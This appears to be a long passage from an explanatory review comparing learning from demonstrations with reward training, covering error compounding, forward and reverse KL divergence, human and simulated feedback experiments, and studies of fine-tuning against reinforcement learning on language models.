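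This is compatible with the table above, where the chance of a slip per step stayed the same as the task got longer. Foster and colleagues show that a fixed number of demonstrations can limit the chance of a slip per run. If slips are independent, the chance per step then roughly halves when the task doubles in length. This is possible because longer demonstrations contain more examples, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step can learn from all of them.

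They also prove that no method can improve on this growth for every problem that meets the conditions, even one that can query the expert as DAgger does. Copying does not have to produce quadratic growth, but how much of this carries over to human teachers depends on the conditions.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The learner is able to represent the expert's policy exactly | The mismatch at each step may again be multiplied by the length of the task, depending on how one measures it |
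| The learner uses the same parameters at every step | With a reward at every step, quadratic growth returns, and querying the expert can reduce it |
| The expert is deterministic | With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, with or without queries |

Chatbots meet the second condition, but human teachers often do not meet the other two. A pharmacist may rely on experience that the model cannot represent, and 40 contractors are likely to write 40 different answers to the same prompt.

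Foster and colleagues used trained neural networks as experts and gave the copies the same architecture, so the first condition held by design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they also made the experts deterministic, and the loss did not grow significantly as they lengthened the tasks from 50 steps to 500. In a third task, where a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

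They also constructed problems in which querying the expert helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but an easy second move can make up for a bad first one. DAgger learns the second move, while a learner with only recorded demonstrations has to master the first. The researchers call this example somewhat contrived, but they expect copying to be unstable in practice in ways current theory doesn't capture.

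Errors can grow faster when a robot chooses from a continuous range of actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states that errors grow at most quadratically when actions are discrete, but that recent work shows no change to the learning procedure can avoid exponential growth in continuous control. A learned steering angle never exactly matches the teacher's, so practically every run contains a disagreement from the first step, and counting the runs without disagreements no longer helps. Exponential growth is the worst case, and the simulated walker performed well even though its actions were also continuous.

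*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a reply to Foster and colleagues, shows that when experts give noisy feedback, querying them about the learner's own behaviour can give guarantees that don't get worse as the task gets longer. Noisy experts are probably a better model of people than the error-free ones in the original DAgger analysis.

### Two directions of KL divergence

How much errors compound depends on which situations a learner trains on. Copying and reward training also differ in how they change the probabilities of different answers to the same prompt.

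Suppose half of the pharmacists' demonstrations advise taking paracetamol instead (answer A) and half advise calling the doctor first (answer B). Let q be this 50/50 distribution and π the model's. There are two ways to measure the KL divergence between them:

Forward: KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/π(y))

Reverse: KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/q(y))

The forward direction averages over the answers people demonstrated, and the reverse direction averages over the answers the model gives.

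| Model's probabilities of A and B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99.9%, 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 100%, 0% | Infinite | 0.69 |

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, and that the forward KL goes to infinity as the model's probability for any demonstrated group of answers approaches zero. The model therefore has to keep some probability on everything in the data, including the occasional bad answer. The reverse KL lets the model drop answers. If the target is split evenly between answers A and B, a model that only gives A has a reverse KL of just 0.69. The reverse KL is large when the model often gives an answer that the target almost never gives. If the demonstrations were 99.9% A and the model still gave A and B equally often, the forward KL would be 0.69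 and the reverse KL 2.76.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls these behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking. The difference matters most when the model can't match the target exactly. Suppose half the demonstrated paths pass a rug on the left and half on the right, but the model can only represent a single bell-shaped spread of paths. Minimising the forward KL centres the spread on the rug, while minimising the reverse KL can place it on one side.

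With the two answers about ibuprofen, though, both measures are zero at a 50/50 split, so a flexible model trained for long enough would reach that split under either measure. Fine-tuning and reward training give different results here mainly because they have different targets.

### Why reward training reweights existing behaviour

The same paper on anisotropy shows that reward training with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to the exact solution given earlier, which is the starting model's behaviour reweighted by the scores. Suppose the starting model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%.

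| Training | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on equal numbers of A and B | 50% | 50% |
| Reward training, equal scores | 90% | 10% |
| Reward training, B one point higher, λ = 1 | 77% | 23% |
| Reward training, B one point higher, λ = 5 | 6% | 94% |

Fine-tuning moves the model to the proportions in the data, regardless of what it did before or whether B is better than A. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a kind of reward training in which the teacher supplies the answers and every word gets the same positive credit. Reward training moves the model only by the amount the scores and λ determine, and equal scores leave it unchanged.

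One theoretical argument for on-policy data is that training on the model's own answers is less likely to disturb behaviour unrelated to the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) simulated a policy with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. Learning the new task by minimising the forward KL reduced the overlap with the old distribution by 0.12, while minimising the reverse KL left the old peak largely intact. How much language models forget in practice has to be measured experimentally.

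As before, reweighting can't add an answer the model never gives. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows a milder version of the problem. It trained a language model to match a teacher model on news facts that the learner didn't know, and changed only the direction of the KL divergence. Accuracy was 38% with the forward KL and 11% with the reverse. On a tool-use task that the learner could already partly do, the gap was smaller, 66% against 56%.

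### Fine-tuning as the choice of a target

Developers can also change the target while still training on demonstrations. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that standard fine-tuning sets a target of 100% for each word shown and 0% for every other word. Over many demonstrations these targets average out to the proportions in the data, but any single demonstration treats its own wording as the only correct one. They propose a more general target for each word:

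Q = γ × (the word shown) + (1 − γ) × (a distribution over alternatives)

Standard fine-tuning has γ = 1. A common variant sets γ to the probability that the model already gives the word, and uses the model's own predictions as the alternatives. If the word is "kidneys" in a demonstration about how ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the target is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the word, which is fine for a quirk of the writer's style but not for the fact the model most needs to learn. Xie and colleagues therefore take the alternatives partly from a teacher model, which can raise the target for "kidneys" if the teacher gives that word a higher probability.

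When a small Qwen model was trained on one set of maths problems, standard fine-tuning lowered its average benchmark score from 14.3% to 13.0%, while the probability-weighted variant raised it to 24.2%. For a Llama model trained on medical reasoning, standard fine-tuning scored higher than the variant, at 47.4% against 38.6%. Xie and colleagues suggest that strict copying may work better when the demonstrations closely match the desired answers. Their own method scored 26.9% in the Qwen test and 47.7% in the Llama test, with language models rather than people as the teachers.

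With all of these targets, the model still continues text from the demonstration. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that this is true however the developers weight the next word. A chatbot trained this way gets no practice at continuing from its own "Yes, that is safe". *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) explains that the direction of the KL divergence can be chosen separately from the source of the text, and some recent methods apply the forward KL to answers the learner wrote. The teacher model then supplies next-word probabilities at each point in the learner's answer, much as DAgger's expert labels the situations the learner reached.

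## Experiments comparing feedback types in simulations and robots

Theory gives no fixed ranking of feedback types, because the best type depends on how reliable the teacher is and what the learner does with the feedback. Experiments can compare types by holding the task fixed and varying the feedback. Most use video games or simulated robots, which come with a known score. Researchers hide the score from the learner during training and use it afterwards to measure performance. The score also makes it easy to replace the human teacher with a program, and many of the results below come from experiments that did this.

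### Human comparisons in place of a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, rated them equal or said they couldn't compare them. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers made the comparisons instead. They trained a reward model on the answers while training the policy to score well on that model, and kept collecting new clips of the policy's latest behaviour for comparison.

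The team collected 700 human comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. At three to five seconds an answer, this took between half an hour and five hours of human time. They also trained some policies on labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher score, and others directly on the score.

On the robot tasks, policies trained on 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the score. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than the program's, though on some tasks they were half as efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often no better than 40% fewer. Three tasks stood out:

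| Task | Result with human labels | Explanation the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | Clearly better than simulated labels | The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright |
| Enduro (a driving game) | Better than the same algorithm trained on the score | People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which a policy seldom manages by chance |
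| Qbert (a puzzle game) | Never got past the first level | Short clips of the game can be confusing |

Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated ones are averages of three or five, so small differences mean little. But Ant and Enduro illustrate that people can reward a step in the right direction before it earns any points, which a simulated teacher that reads the score cannot do.

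Comparisons also work for behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips by making about 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues used the simulated teacher to test individual parts of the method. On robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on the exact total score of each clip, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On Atari, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better. They say people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but this test could not measure that difference because the simulated teacher never gave an inconsistent score.

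The timing of the labels also mattered. When the program labelled clips only at the start of training, some policies for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. DAgger addresses a similar problem in learning from demonstrations.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six involved robots that walk, run or swim, one involved a robot arm sweeping an object into a hole, and three involved driving in traffic. All the feedback came from a program with access to the true reward and to policies already trained to perform well, called experts.

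| Feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10, based on the total reward in a segment of behaviour |
| Comparison | Which of two segments had the higher total reward |
| Demonstration | A segment by an expert |
| Correction | A poorer segment, paired with an expert's better one from the same starting point |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
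| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups had the higher average reward |

For each kind, the researchers generated about 10,000 pieces of feedback on segments of up to 50 steps. They trained a reward model on each dataset and a policy on each reward model, and repeated this with five datasets. The feedback was passive, meaning the program produced all of it before the new policies began training.

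Agents trained on some kinds of error-free feedback matched the experts in three environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, every kind of feedback did much worse than training on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which is evidence against the common assumption that comparisons are the best choice.

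These results are weaker evidence about what kind of feedback to ask people for. The 10,000 segments contain about 500,000 steps, so each description summarises roughly 50 steps in an exact number, while a comparison gives only one of two answers. The same number of descriptions and comparisons therefore doesn't provide equal information or require equal effort. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would need between 8 and 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons. Judging 10,000 groups of joint angles and motor commands would probably be much harder, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect. When they reduced the amount of feedback, results worsened less with comparisons than with ratings or descriptions. This may be partly because they had calculated the rating bands and the groups from the full dataset.

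The researchers simulated mistakes by adding random noise to the rewards behind the feedback, while keeping the results within the original range. A noisy rating moves up or down the scale. A comparison flips if the noise reverses the order of the two segments, so comparisons between segments with similar rewards go wrong most often. For demonstrations, the researchers added noise to the recorded situations and actions.

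Descriptions were the most robust to noise, with Swimmer the main exception. Noise reduced agreement with the true reward more for reward models trained on ratings or on comparisons. Some noise occasionally improved the final policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between similar segments.

The noise leaves out much of what makes human mistakes harmful. A person who steers badly reaches a new situation and has to continue from there. The program altered the recording without running the task again, so one error never led to another. The comparisons also contained few errors on easy pairs, which people sometimes get wrong by misclicking or misunderstanding the task. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for such errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

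The study also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. In the Humanoid environment, policies came close to expert performance despite relatively poor agreement, while in Ant, policies were disappointing despite high agreement.

Metz and colleagues combined all six reward models by averaging their predictions, with or without extra weight for the more confident models. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single kind in Walker2d. In earlier HalfCheetah trials with a simpler method and five kinds of feedback, every pair that excluded corrections, the weakest kind, did better than either of its members alone. Combining more kinds of feedback can help, but a poor reward model can make a simple average worse.

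### Combining feedback on a robot arm

Developers can also use different kinds of feedback in sequence. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) first trains a policy to imitate demonstrations, then improves it with a reward model trained on preference labels and the demonstrations. This second stage lets the policy outperform the demonstrator.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a single reward model on three kinds of feedback. The person can give a demonstration, by guiding a robot arm through the whole task; a correction, by pushing the arm to change part of a movement; or a preference, by ranking several of its attempts. For demonstrations and corrections, the program generates slightly altered copies of the person's movement and trains the reward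 model to score the original above them. This is a version of the choice-based account of feedback, with nearby trajectories as the options. The method assumes that the altered copies are worse, which might not be true if the person's hand was unsteady.

The comparison of feedback types used only simulated teachers. A simulated arm had to carry a cup of coffee close to a table or keep it from passing over a laptop, and each method received six pieces of feedback. Two pieces of each of the three kinds produced lower regret (the reward lost relative to the best possible trajectory) than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. The combination did about as well as an existing method that was given the task features that might matter in advance.

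Corrections did best among the single kinds of feedback, but timing may explain this. The simulated teacher gave all six demonstrations before the robot updated its reward model, whereas it gave each correction after seeing the result of the previous one. Mehta and Losey attribute the difference to this timing, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of corrections from the benefit of responding to the learner.

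Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks. Each person used four algorithms, giving about six pieces of feedback each time. The combined method had lower regret than all three alternatives when the task was to stay away from the user. In the other two tasks (carrying a cup near the table, and scooping and pouring), it clearly beat two of the three. Two of the alternatives received only demonstrations, and the third received demonstrations and preferences. Because the algorithms differed as well as the feedback, the study doesn't show how much the mixture of feedback contributed.

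People also chose to teach differently than the simulations had assumed. With two of the algorithms, participants could correct part of the robot's movement instead of demonstrating the whole task again. None did, because the robot was still far from what they wanted after two demonstrations, and a correction is useful only if most of the behaviour is worth keeping. Participants thought the robot learned better with the combined method, but they didn't rate it as significantly easier to teach.

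### Praise, criticism and a learner that improves

A person can also score a learner's actions as it performs them, for example by pressing one button for praise and another for criticism. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, trains a model to predict these scores and chooses actions with high predicted scores. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER fits the model to all the scores collected so far and assumes that a score depends only on the quality of the action, not on the learner's current policy.

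*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports experiments that contradict this assumption, because the scores people gave also depended on how the learner was currently behaving. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes how a teacher may praise a mediocre action that improves on what the learner usually does, then criticise the same action once the learner can do better. People may also stop praising good behaviour once they expect it.

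This can mislead a learner that treats the scores as fixed. Suppose someone is teaching a robot to come when called. Staying put is worth 0, coming halfway 1 and coming all the way 2. The person scores each action by how much better it is than the robot's usual behavior at the time.

| Robot's habit | Scores it receives |
|---|---|
| Staying put | +1 for coming halfway, ten times |
| Coming halfway | 0 for coming halfway, five times; +1 for coming all the way, five times |
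| Coming all the way | 0 for coming all the way, each time |

By the end of the second row, coming halfway has an average score of 10/15, or 0.67, and coming all the way has an average of 1. A robot that picks the action with the highest average now comes all the way, and the person gives it 0 because they expect this. After three such scores, the average for coming all the way is 5/8, or 0.63, so the robot goes back to coming halfway. The person gives it −1, and it soon comes all the way again, but it will return to coming halfway ten times in all before the negative scores cancel the early positive ones. Although the person was consistent throughout, the robot still learned to prefer the worse action for a while.

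The 2017 paper's alternative is called COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans). It treats the score as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the total reward to expect from following the current policy throughout. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the policy does on average. After each score f, COACH changes the policy's parameters in proportion to:

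f × ∇ log π(a|s)

The second factor is the direction of parameter change that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and a score of 0 changes nothing. In the example, the early praise moves the robot from staying put to coming halfway and then has no further effect. Scores of 0 for coming all the way leave the robot in the habit of coming halfway.

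According to the paper, COACH converges to a local optimum under this kind of feedback, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. A person also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, but this demonstration on one robot was not a broad test with many teachers. The paper leaves open how people form their impression of the learner's policy and how accurate that impression is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks and suggests using demonstrations to provide the initial policy, which a person would then improve with live scores.

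COACH learns only while someone is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues considered it infeasible for a person to give feedback throughout training on Atari games, which can take thousands of hours of play to learn. A reward model can keep training the policy after the person has left, but it relies on the person's earlier judgements remaining valid.

Comparisons partly avoid the problem. If a person judges two clips from the same starting situation against the same expectation, the expectation doesn't affect how they rank the clips. Christiano and colleagues' clips generally began in different situations, where expectations may differ. Metz and colleagues' simulated raters used fixed bands of total reward, so their standards didn't change as the learner improved. Their results for ratings therefore don't test the effect that COACH was designed to handle.

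### Estimating reliability separately for each kind of feedback

People may also be better at one kind of feedback than another. Ghosal and colleagues estimated a separate rationality parameter, β, for each kind. They told the teacher which reward to pursue, collected feedback and found the β that made the teacher's choices most probable. They then used that β to infer a different, unknown reward.

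In simulations, the program gave 20 pieces of feedback of each kind for this calibration and five more for the unknown reward. One test used demonstrators who were short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moments. A learner that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, compared with 11% for one that estimated β and 5% for one that knew the exact biases.

The researchers also tested the method with seven people on a grid of coloured squares, where the screen showed how many points each colour was worth. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of point values. To demonstrate, they steered a marker with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and it kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. They had unlimited time to compare routes and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

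The researchers estimated β from four sets of points and tested the learner on the fifth, which gave 35 tests. Estimating β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The 35 tests came from only seven people, so they aren't independent.

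The study supports measuring reliability, but it doesn't show that people are generally worse at demonstrations, because the researchers deliberately made demonstrations harder. The interface can affect how well people give any kind of feedback. Calibration may be harder outside the laboratory because it requires people to pursue an assigned goal.

### Letting the learner choose its questions

A learner that chooses its questions can calculate how much each possible answer would change its beliefs and pick the question with the largest expected change. The best question depends on β, as in the rug example, so a learner that overestimates a person's reliability may ask for a demonstration when it should ask for a comparison.

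The learner may also trust the answer too much. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a teacher whose β was 1 for demonstrations and lower for everything else, while the learner assumed β = 10 throughout. The learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, which was reasonable, but it interpreted them badly. Using the correct β to interpret answers helped more than using it to choose questions. The reverse was true in their test with poor demonstrators and excellent comparisons, where the main problem was asking for the wrong kind of feedback.

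Christiano and colleagues used simulated labels to test how much a learner gains by choosing its questions instead of asking at random, which neither earlier test showed. Their method trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this led to worse performance than random questions. The researchers call the method a crude approximation and say that a learner should ideally estimate how valuable an answer would be. Predictions can differ on a pair even if the answer would make little difference to the best policy.

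The test gave both learners the same number of labels, so it didn't measure human time saved. A simulated teacher answers every question instantly, but an informative question may take a person longer to answer. Christiano and colleagues noticed this when they varied clip length. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but took longer to judge. Ghosal and colleagues also left time and mental effort out of their calculations.

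The reward model produced the main saving in the 2017 experiments by letting people judge less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Asking better questions could save only part of that $36, but it would save more if the labels came from a highly paid expert, such as a cardiologist.

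## Experiments on language models: worked examples against rewards

To compare examples with rewards, researchers can take two copies of a language model, fine-tune one on worked answers and reward the other for its own correct answers to the same questions. They then test both on tasks that differ from the training tasks (out-of-distribution tests). The best-known result comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning, in this case with an automatically checked reward.

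Chu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" during training, and with turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

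| Score under the changed rule | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. Both methods improved performance under the training rule, but only reward training helped under the new one. The gains in the card game were small, and the reward-trained model still failed to solve about 85% of games.

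The collapse in navigation may come mostly from giving answers the prompt doesn't permit, rather than from poor route-finding. A model that answers "northeast" when only turns are permitted scores zero, even if that direction is correct. The rule on permitted answers never changed during training, so the model could match every demonstration while ignoring that part of the prompt.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments on card arithmetic and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Fine-tuned models handled new instructions well if their training instructions had varied. Including worked reasoning in the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles, such as larger grids and hands of five cards. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reward training on the paper's benchmarks.

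### Giving both methods the same number of answers

The two methods also tend to use different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. For reward training, they sampled eight answers to each problem, while a typical fine-tuning set has one answer per problem.

The reward algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group:

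A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reward training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes part of reward training's advantage to this filtering and proposes filtering the fine-tuning data too.

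Hou and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on one correct answer per problem. The answers came from the reward-trained model, from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or from a mixture of the two. The researchers tested the resulting models on five maths benchmarks and twelve general reasoning benchmarks covering subjects such as science, medicine and planning. The last column below is recalculated from their published scores, leaving out two related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+.

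| Training | Maths | General reasoning | General reasoning without the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Rewards | 50.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Answers from the reward-trained model | 51.3 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 70% from the reward-trained model, 30% from the stronger one | 51.9 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Answers from the stronger model | 50.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

All the fine-tuned models did about as well as the reward-trained one at maths, but they lagged in general reasoning. Much of that gap comes from the two omitted benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, guessing would score about 10%, but the model trained on the stronger model's answers scored 1.1%. This suggests that the marking program often couldn't find an answer in the expected form. Without these two benchmarks, the model trained on the 70/30 mixture scores within 0.2 points of the reward-trained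 one. Leaving them out after seeing the results is a judgement call, and other benchmarks may have similar problems, but the original averages clearly measure more than reasoning.

Hou and colleagues then fine-tuned on more answers. Matching the 39,623 correct answers that reward training had produced closed most of the gap in general reasoning. Next they matched the total number of answers sampled during reward training, about 138,000, of which about 98,600 had been wrong. With that many answers from the reward-trained model, fine-tuning gave an average score of 43.7, compared with 43.8 for reward training itself. A 90/10 mixture with the stronger model's answers gave 44.4, while the stronger model's answers alone gave 36.7.

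The paper concludes that fine-tuning on a good mixture can generalise better than reward training, but the evidence is thin. The 0.6-point lead is about the size of its standard error, which covers only the choice of test questions. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reward training scored 42.5.

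Copying wrong answers did no harm, perhaps because much of their reasoning was sound. Two language models that inspected a sample of the wrong answers judged the intermediate steps fully or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones barely changed the average, which went from 43.7 to 43.4.

Most of the examples in the successful sets came from a model that had already gone through reward training. The experiment therefore shows that worked examples can pass on what a model learned through reward training, but not that a developer could have obtained such examples without it.

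### Why a weaker teacher's answers can work better

The reward-trained model was trained from the learner, so its answers resembled what the learner might have written. Suppose a learner answers a question wrongly 75% of the time, correctly in its usual style 20% of the time, and correctly in a stronger model's style 5% of the time. One set of demonstrations contains the learner's own correct answers, in the proportions in which it produces them, and another contains only answers in the stronger model's style.

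| | Wrong | Correct, usual style | Correct, stronger model's style | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0 |
| Perfect copy of the learner's own correct answers | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| Perfect copy of the stronger model's answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

Both copies always answer correctly, but the second has changed more than twice as much, and the additional change is all in style. Fine-tuning also pushes hardest on unfamiliar words, because the push on a demonstrated word's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gives that word. A word with a probability of 1% gets about ten times the push of a word with a probability of 90%.

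Karan, Chen and Du (2026) prove in *Finetuning with Sampling* that the closest distribution to the starting model, among those that contain only correct answers, is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. This is the change in the middle row.

Like reward training, this recipe fails if the learner never answers correctly. Karan and colleagues therefore begin with an expert's answer and rewrite it step by step. At each step, a program proposes a new version and rejects it if it no longer reaches the right answer or, for factual material, no longer contains the same facts. Otherwise, it accepts the new version with probability

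min(1, [p(new) × κ(old | new)] / [p(old) × κ(new | old)])

where p is the probability the learner gives to a version and κ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, the program always accepts a version the learner finds more probable, and accepts one half as probable half the time. The expert's answer gradually turns into something the learner might have written. Karan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the rewritten answers often generalised better and forgot less than strong on-policy methods, on tasks that included chemistry and mathematics.

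### Rare solution methods

Familiarity can't explain why a mixture of sources did better than the reward-trained model's answers alone. Hou and colleagues think more answers help partly because they include a greater variety of solution methods. They used the language model Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each answer, such as parity arguments or the pigeonhole principle, and found 138. A few were very common and many were rare. With one answer per problem from the reward-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times, compared with 132 with eight answers per problem.

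In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on answers that used the more common methods. They then compared how often this model and one trained on the unrestricted set used the rare methods in a test.

| Uses of rare methods | Trained without them | Trained on the unrestricted set |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all answers | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 40 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+, all answers | 431 | 589 |
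| MMLU-Pro+, correct answers | 21 | 84 |

The rare examples led the model to use these methods somewhat more often and to get the right answer much more often when it did. However, the counts don't include how many of those questions the first model solved with a more common method, so they can't show how much of the improvement in scores is due to the rare methods.

Hou and colleagues also prove a result for a very simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each question has K correct methods, one common and the rest rare. When K is large, a fine-tuned model can answer new questions that need a particular method if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations. If it makes up 1/K or less, the model gives the right answer at most half the time. With reward training, the model learns every method equally well. The reward-training result assumes, unrealistically,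 that the model starts with no preference between methods and that the training calculation takes every possible answer into account. Real training uses only the answers the model samples, which may never include a rare method.

### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that researchers in some studies stopped fine-tuning too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths answers from Qwen3-32B, each with long reasoning that included false starts and checks. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, little better at other tasks, and worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, its performance on several other tasks first dropped, then rose above the starting model's.

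The table gives final scores for this and three other training sets of about 20,000 examples. Two of them use the same maths questions.

| Training examples | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Model's answers with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same answers without the exploratory reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
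| Full reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Solutions written by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

The model's answers grew much longer early in training and then shortened as performance recovered. Ren and colleagues think the model first copied the length of the demonstrations and only later learned their useful parts, such as checking a result. The recovery was weaker in smaller models, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every benchmark despite the good examples.

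This study appears to disagree with the previous one about repetition. For the same number of training steps, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,500 examples than from one pass through 20,000, with science scores of 59.9% and 46.8%, for instance. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set was worse than using more distinct answers. The results may differ because long reasoning by a stronger model is hard to copy in one pass, whereas Hou and colleagues' best answers were already close to what their learner could write. In both studies, more variety helped when the number of passes stayed the same.

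Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same questions and the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general abilities were mixed. The fine-tuning examples came from a model more than twice the learner's size, while GRPO had only a checker. The two methods also used different amounts of computing. The researchers don't claim that fine-tuning is better in general.

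### Learning new skills and keeping old ones

An out-of-distribution test can measure whether a model has gained a new skill or kept an old one. In Chu and colleagues' text navigation task, the starting model already got 80.8% of steps right under the changed rule, so fine-tuning destroyed an ability the model already had. In the card game, the model started at 11.5%, so that was more a test of learning something new.

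According to Karan and colleagues' summary, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the extent to which a model lost old abilities was correlated with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting one. The paper's explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and reward training on the model's own answers tends towards the solution closest to the starting model. In the worked example above, that is the policy with a divergence of 1.39.

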